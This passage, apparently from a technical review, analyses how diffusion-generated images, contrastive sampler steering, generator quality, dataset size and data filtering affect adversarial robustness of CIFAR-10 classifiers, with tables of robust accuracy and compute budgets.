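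$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,e_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;e_t .$$

The fraction is a guess at the finished image, and the last term puts back part of the noise. Plain DDIM uses $e_t=\hat e_\theta(x_t,t)$. Contrastive-DP adds the gradient of a contrastive loss:

$$e_t=\hat e_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell_{\mathrm{contra}}(x_t,x_p).$$

The step subtracts more of $e_t$ than it adds back, so the extra term moves the image in the direction that lowers the contrastive loss. The strength $\lambda$ controls how far the image moves. The diffusion model does not need retraining.

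A common contrastive loss is InfoNCE. With $h$ for the embedding, $x_p$ for a partner image that should stay close to $x$, and $\tau$ for a constant that controls how strongly the most similar images dominate,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{contra}}(x,x_p)=-\log\frac{e^{h(x)^\top h(x_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{h(x)^\top h(x_k)/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when $x$ moves towards its partner and away from the rest. It ignores class labels, so it pushes two dogs apart as readily as a dog and a cat. Another version, hard negative mining, concentrates on images that are similar to $x$ but probably belong to another class. In a two-class simulation, both versions spread the samples of each class into a ring, and a version that knew the true classes separated them better. Steering therefore doesn't simply produce the wider class spacing that the theory recommends.

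Ouyang and colleagues trained three classifiers for each setting and tested them with AutoAttack. They applied the steering to both DDIM and DDPM, the slower original sampler. The table gives average robust accuracy with its standard deviation. The last column adds the standard error of each difference, calculated from those deviations.

| Sampler and number of images | Plain | Steered | Difference (standard error) |
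|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 50,000 | 56.29 ± 0.15% | 56.60 ± 0.17% | +0.31 (0.13) |
| DDIM, 200,000 | 57.83 ± 0.28% | 58.24 ± 0.20% | +0.41 (0.20) |
| DDIM, 1,000,000 | 59.85 ± 0.26% | 59.99 ± 0.23% | +0.14 (0.20) |
| DDPM, 50,000 | 56.30 ± 0.06% | 56.18 ± 0.10% | −0.12 (0.07) |
| DDPM, 200,000 | 58.28 ± 0.09% | 58.62 ± 0.12% | +0.34 (0.09) |
| DDPM, 1,000,000 | 59.03 ± 0.16% | 59.74 ± 0.26% | +0.71 (0.18) |

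With three runs per method, a difference has to be about three standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. None of the DDIM gains is that large. The DDPM gains at 200,000 and one million images are, but neither would remain significant after correcting for six comparisons. The results are more convincing when combined. The average difference is 0.30 points with a standard error of about 0.06, so steering probably helps a little. This assumes that each run used newly generated images. If the three runs shared one set, the standard deviations leave out the variation between sets of generated images.

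Part of the largest gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy. With a million DDPM images, steering raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.56, from 86.86% to 86.30%. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, robust accuracy rose from 56.01% to 56.27%, which is within the noise.

Generating more images raised robust accuracy more than steering did. Going from 50,000 to 200,000 plain DDIM images added 1.54 points. If each doubling adds the same amount, steering's 0.31-point gain at 50,000 images matches the gain from generating about a third more images, and its 0.41-point gain at 200,000 matches the gain from about 40% more. Steering needs a forward and a backward pass through the embedding network at every denoising step, so it saves generation time only if those passes lengthen sampling by less than a third at 50,000 images, or less than 40%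 at 200,000.

### Better generators

Wang and colleagues kept the training recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues almost unchanged and replaced the DDPM images with EDM images. With a million images, 800 epochs and the same WRN-28-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.96% and clean accuracy from 87.33% to 91.43%. Label smoothing may account for about half a percentage point of the gain in robust accuracy.

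The new generator also reduced the number of images needed. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs, while Gowal and colleagues had earlier used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs to reach 63.38%.

One experiment isolated image quality by varying the number of denoising steps in EDM, both for a version that generates a requested class and for an unconditional version whose images need pseudo-labels. Every set contained the most confidently classified million of five million images, so the differences can't be due to some sets being filtered and others not.

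| Denoising steps | FID, requested class | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Most of the improvement comes between five and ten steps. Going from ten steps to 20 adds about half a point, and further steps add nothing. Even with the five-step images, the network does better than the 54.37% it reached without generated data.

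Class-conditional images made in ten steps gave a more robust classifier than unconditional images made in 20, despite a worse FID. One likely reason is label accuracy. The labeller for the unconditional images was right on 96.15% of test images, and by the rough estimate from Gowal and colleagues' labeller experiment, its errors would lower robustness by about half a point. That would be over half of the 0.90-point gap at 20 steps.

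A better sampler can also improve the images from an existing diffusion model without adding sampling time. Wang and colleagues took one trained model and changed only the sampler. The DDIM solver took 3.75 hours to generate five million images, which had an FID of 10.06 and gave 60.53% robust accuracy. EDM's solver and noise schedule took 3.62 hours, lowered the FID to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy to 61.46%. This gain of 0.93 points is larger than any million-image gain from filtering in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, and it doesn't require discarding images.

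Diffusion models can also help adversarial training in ways other than supplying images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a training signal that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model, which consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets. This method can be combined with training on generated images, filtered or not.

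### More images and longer training

With training fixed at 400 epochs, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 59.91% robust accuracy with 200,000 EDM images, 62.76% with 500,000 and 63.35% with the selected million. Accuracy rose only slightly with more images, to 64.05% with five million and 64.53% with 50 million.

Short training explains much of this plateau, because 400 epochs draw only 14 million generated images and leave most of a 50-million set unused. Robust accuracy kept rising when Wang and colleagues trained longer on 20 million images with larger batches.

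| Epochs | Real images only | With 20 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.57% | 63.69% |
| 800 | 53.13% | 65.66% |
| 1,600 | not reported | 67.14% |
| 2,400 | not reported | 67.31% |

Longer training lowered robust accuracy when the network had only the 50,000 real images, because it began to memorise them. A large generated set removes this limit on training length, so the benefit of more images depends on having enough computation to train on them.

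Gowal and colleagues had found a similar gain with DDPM images when they went from one million to 100 million images and extended training from 800 to 2,000 epochs. Robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 63.38% for the WRN-28-10 and from 63.58% to 66.10% for the larger WRN-70-16, the best result without external data at the time. Wang and colleagues then trained the same large network for 2,000 epochs on 50 million unfiltered EDM images and reached 70.69%, which was 4.58 points above the previous best of 66.11% under AutoAttack.

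### Dividing computation between network and data

The choice between a larger network, more images and better images is a question of how to divide a budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, answered it for CIFAR-10 by fitting formulas to more than 200 training runs. They varied the network from 6 to 316 million weights and the generated set from 5 to 100 million images, and used seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54. In these runs the networks saw almost every image only once. With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of images and $F$ for their FID, one of the formulas for the test loss is

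$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{u}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{v},$$

where the other letters are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. The last term is a floor that depends only on image quality, so a larger set can't make up for a poor generator.

Filtering changes both $D$ and $F$. Rebuffi and colleagues found that selecting a million DDPM images by confidence raised the FID from 3.28 to 6.84. The published floors are 0.48 for a perfect generator and 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, which implies that $v$ is about 0.15. With that value, the formula gives a floor about 10% higher at an FID of 6.84 than at 3.28. This estimate is rough because Bartoldson and colleagues degraded their images by shortening the denoising, whereas selection raises the FID by removing variety.

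The fits also show how to use additional computation. With images from five-step EDM, most of it should go into a larger network. With the best generators, network size and number of images should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the network that reached 70.69% was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and reached 71.59%.

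Their largest run reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record for CIFAR-10 at the time of publication. It used 300 million different images from three generators, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one, and they describe no selection step. A smaller run on generated images alone reached 71.7%. The records of 70.69% and 73.71% came from better generators, more images and longer training, without a filter. A filter might still have helped, since neither group tested one at that scale.

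The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. This is probably because the attack changes some images so much that they no longer show the labelled object, and a few clearly show a different one. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%.

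Preliminary results indicate that the attacks used in training can do this too. Images near a class boundary should be the easiest to change this way, which would effectively give them a wrong label during adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues don't test this, but it could be another reason the hardest images reduce robustness.

### When to keep easy images, hard images or all of them

Larger unfiltered sets aren't always better in ordinary training. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed that pruning by distance from the decision boundary can give higher accuracy with fewer examples. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) covers their setting and extends it to data with wrong labels.

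The model has two classes and examples $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. Three unit vectors determine everything else:

- $w_*$ gives the true labels, $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top w_*)$.
- $w_g$ gives the training labels, $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top w_g)$. The paper calls it the generator, but it plays the part of the labeller here, since the examples themselves come from the true distribution.
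- $w_o$ scores the examples. A filter for easy examples keeps those with $|x^\top w_o|$ above a threshold, and a filter for hard ones keeps those below it.

The labeller's error rate is the angle between $w_g$ and $w_*$ divided by 180°. A labeller that is wrong on 4% of examples is therefore 7.2° off. The final classifier is linear and fitted with squared loss.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove which filter gives the lowest test error when data are abundant and every filter must keep the same fraction. When the scoring direction is nearly perfect, the best filter keeps the hardest examples if the labeller is also nearly perfect, and the easiest if the labeller is imperfect.

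Easy examples have an advantage because an imperfect labeller errs only on examples between its own boundary and the true one, and most of these are close to both. With the labeller 7.2° off, a mislabelled example at least 0.5 from the true boundary must be at least about four standard deviations from the centre in the plane of $w_g$ and $w_*$. Far fewer than one example in a thousand is both mislabelled and that far from the true boundary. A filter that uses the true boundary can therefore remove nearly all the wrong labels by keeping only easy examples.

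This result holds only if the scoring network is better than the labeller. Often the two are the same network. For example, Wang and colleagues used one WRN-28-10 to both label and score the images in their unconditional sets. In the linear model with unlimited data, a filter that uses the same network for both has no effect, as with logistic regression in the earlier worked example.

The theorem compares filters with each other. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested whether filtering beats using all the data, by varying the fraction kept and comparing hard examples with random ones.

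| | Good labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Many examples | Keep a small, hard part | Keep everything |

"Few" and "many" examples are relative to the dimension $d$. The settings printed for the good labeller can't all be right, because the scoring direction and the labeller both match the true direction exactly, yet are listed as 60° apart. This may be a misprint, since the formula and the simulations agree closely elsewhere in the paper.

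An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes, showed a similar switch. A single network assigned the pseudo-labels and scored the images. Keeping easy images worked better when that network was trained on only 160,000 photographs, but when it was trained on all 1.2 million, keeping hard ones worked better and nearly matched training on the true labels. The linear theorem doesn't directly explain this result, because one network did both the labeling and the scoring.

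This analysis and the setting it takes from Sorscher and colleagues both concern errors on unaltered examples, not adversarial loss. Still, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, so a pool that is large enough for ordinary training may be too small for adversarial training. In that case, it would be better to keep every image, or to keep the easy ones if some must be removed. This would also fit Dong and colleagues' finding that the harder half of CIFAR-10 is better for ordinary training and the easier half is better for adversarial training.

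### A budget for keeping one image in five

Wang and colleagues report enough timing detail to compare a filter with the whole pool at a known amount of compute. Generating five million class-conditional images took 10.92 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 43.7 GPU-hours. Training a WRN-28-10 took 3.45 minutes per epoch on four GPUs, so 400 epochs take 92 GPU-hours.

Scoring by confidence takes one forward pass per image. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with TRADES and a ten-step attack takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes per image. Over 400 epochs, training processes 20 million images, which takes the equivalent of 540 million passes. Scoring five million images with a network of the same size adds just under 1%, or 0.9 GPU-hours.

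| Training set | Epochs | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total GPU-hours | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring million of five | 400 | 43.7 | 0.9 | 92 | 136.6 | 63.35% |
| All five million | 400 | 43.7 | 0 | 92 | 135.7 | 64.05% |
| Best-scoring million of five | 800 | 43.7 | 0.9 | 184 | 228.6 | 63.96% |
| All five million | 800 | 43.7 | 0 | 184 | 227.7 | 65.40% |

Using the whole pool takes slightly less compute than filtering it and gives a better classifier in both comparisons. The lead grows from 0.70 to 1.44 points when training lasts twice as long, probably because the network sees each selected image five times as often as each image in the whole pool.

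The share of real images was 30% in all four runs, so it can't explain the difference. Lowering it to 20% raised the whole-pool results slightly further, to 64.25% and 65.53%. The time estimates are approximate because they are based on timings for batches of 2,048 images, while the 400-epoch runs used batches of 512 and the 800-epoch runs used batches of 1,024.

Filtering could still make sense if the selected set allowed much shorter training, as it did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with boundary images. Here both training runs are equally long, so discarding four million images saves no training time.

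Another alternative is to generate only one million images and use them all. Generation then takes 8.7 GPU-hours instead of 43.7, and skipping the scoring brings the total saving to about 36 GPU-hours, enough for 156 more epochs. Going from 400 to 800 epochs raised the selected million's result by 0.61 points, so 156 more epochs might add about a quarter of a point. A filtered million would have to beat an unselected million by more than that to justify the extra compute. Wang and colleagues didn't train on an unselected million, so we don't know whether theirs does.

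More complex scores take more compute, so filtering with them must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile. For five million images, the ordinary gradient norm would take about 2.6 GPU-hours if an efficient method for per-image gradients is available. The robust gradient norm would take about 20 GPU-hours, equivalent to 85 epochs of training.

A strict filter also takes more compute as the set grows. The run that reached 70.69% used about 440 GPU-hours to generate 50 million images and 2,650 to train on them. Generating 250 million images and keeping 50 million would have added about 1,750 GPU-hours, increasing the total by more than half.

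A mild filter takes much less compute. Dropping the worst 5% of five million images and generating replacements would add about three GPU-hours, including scoring. Using that time for training instead would allow about 14 more epochs and add perhaps 0.05 points, so a mild filter that gained 0.1 points would be a better use of it. Confirming such a small gain would take far longer. With the standard deviation of 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues measured, it would require about 13 runs with the filter and 13 without, or roughly 2,400 GPU-hours of training.
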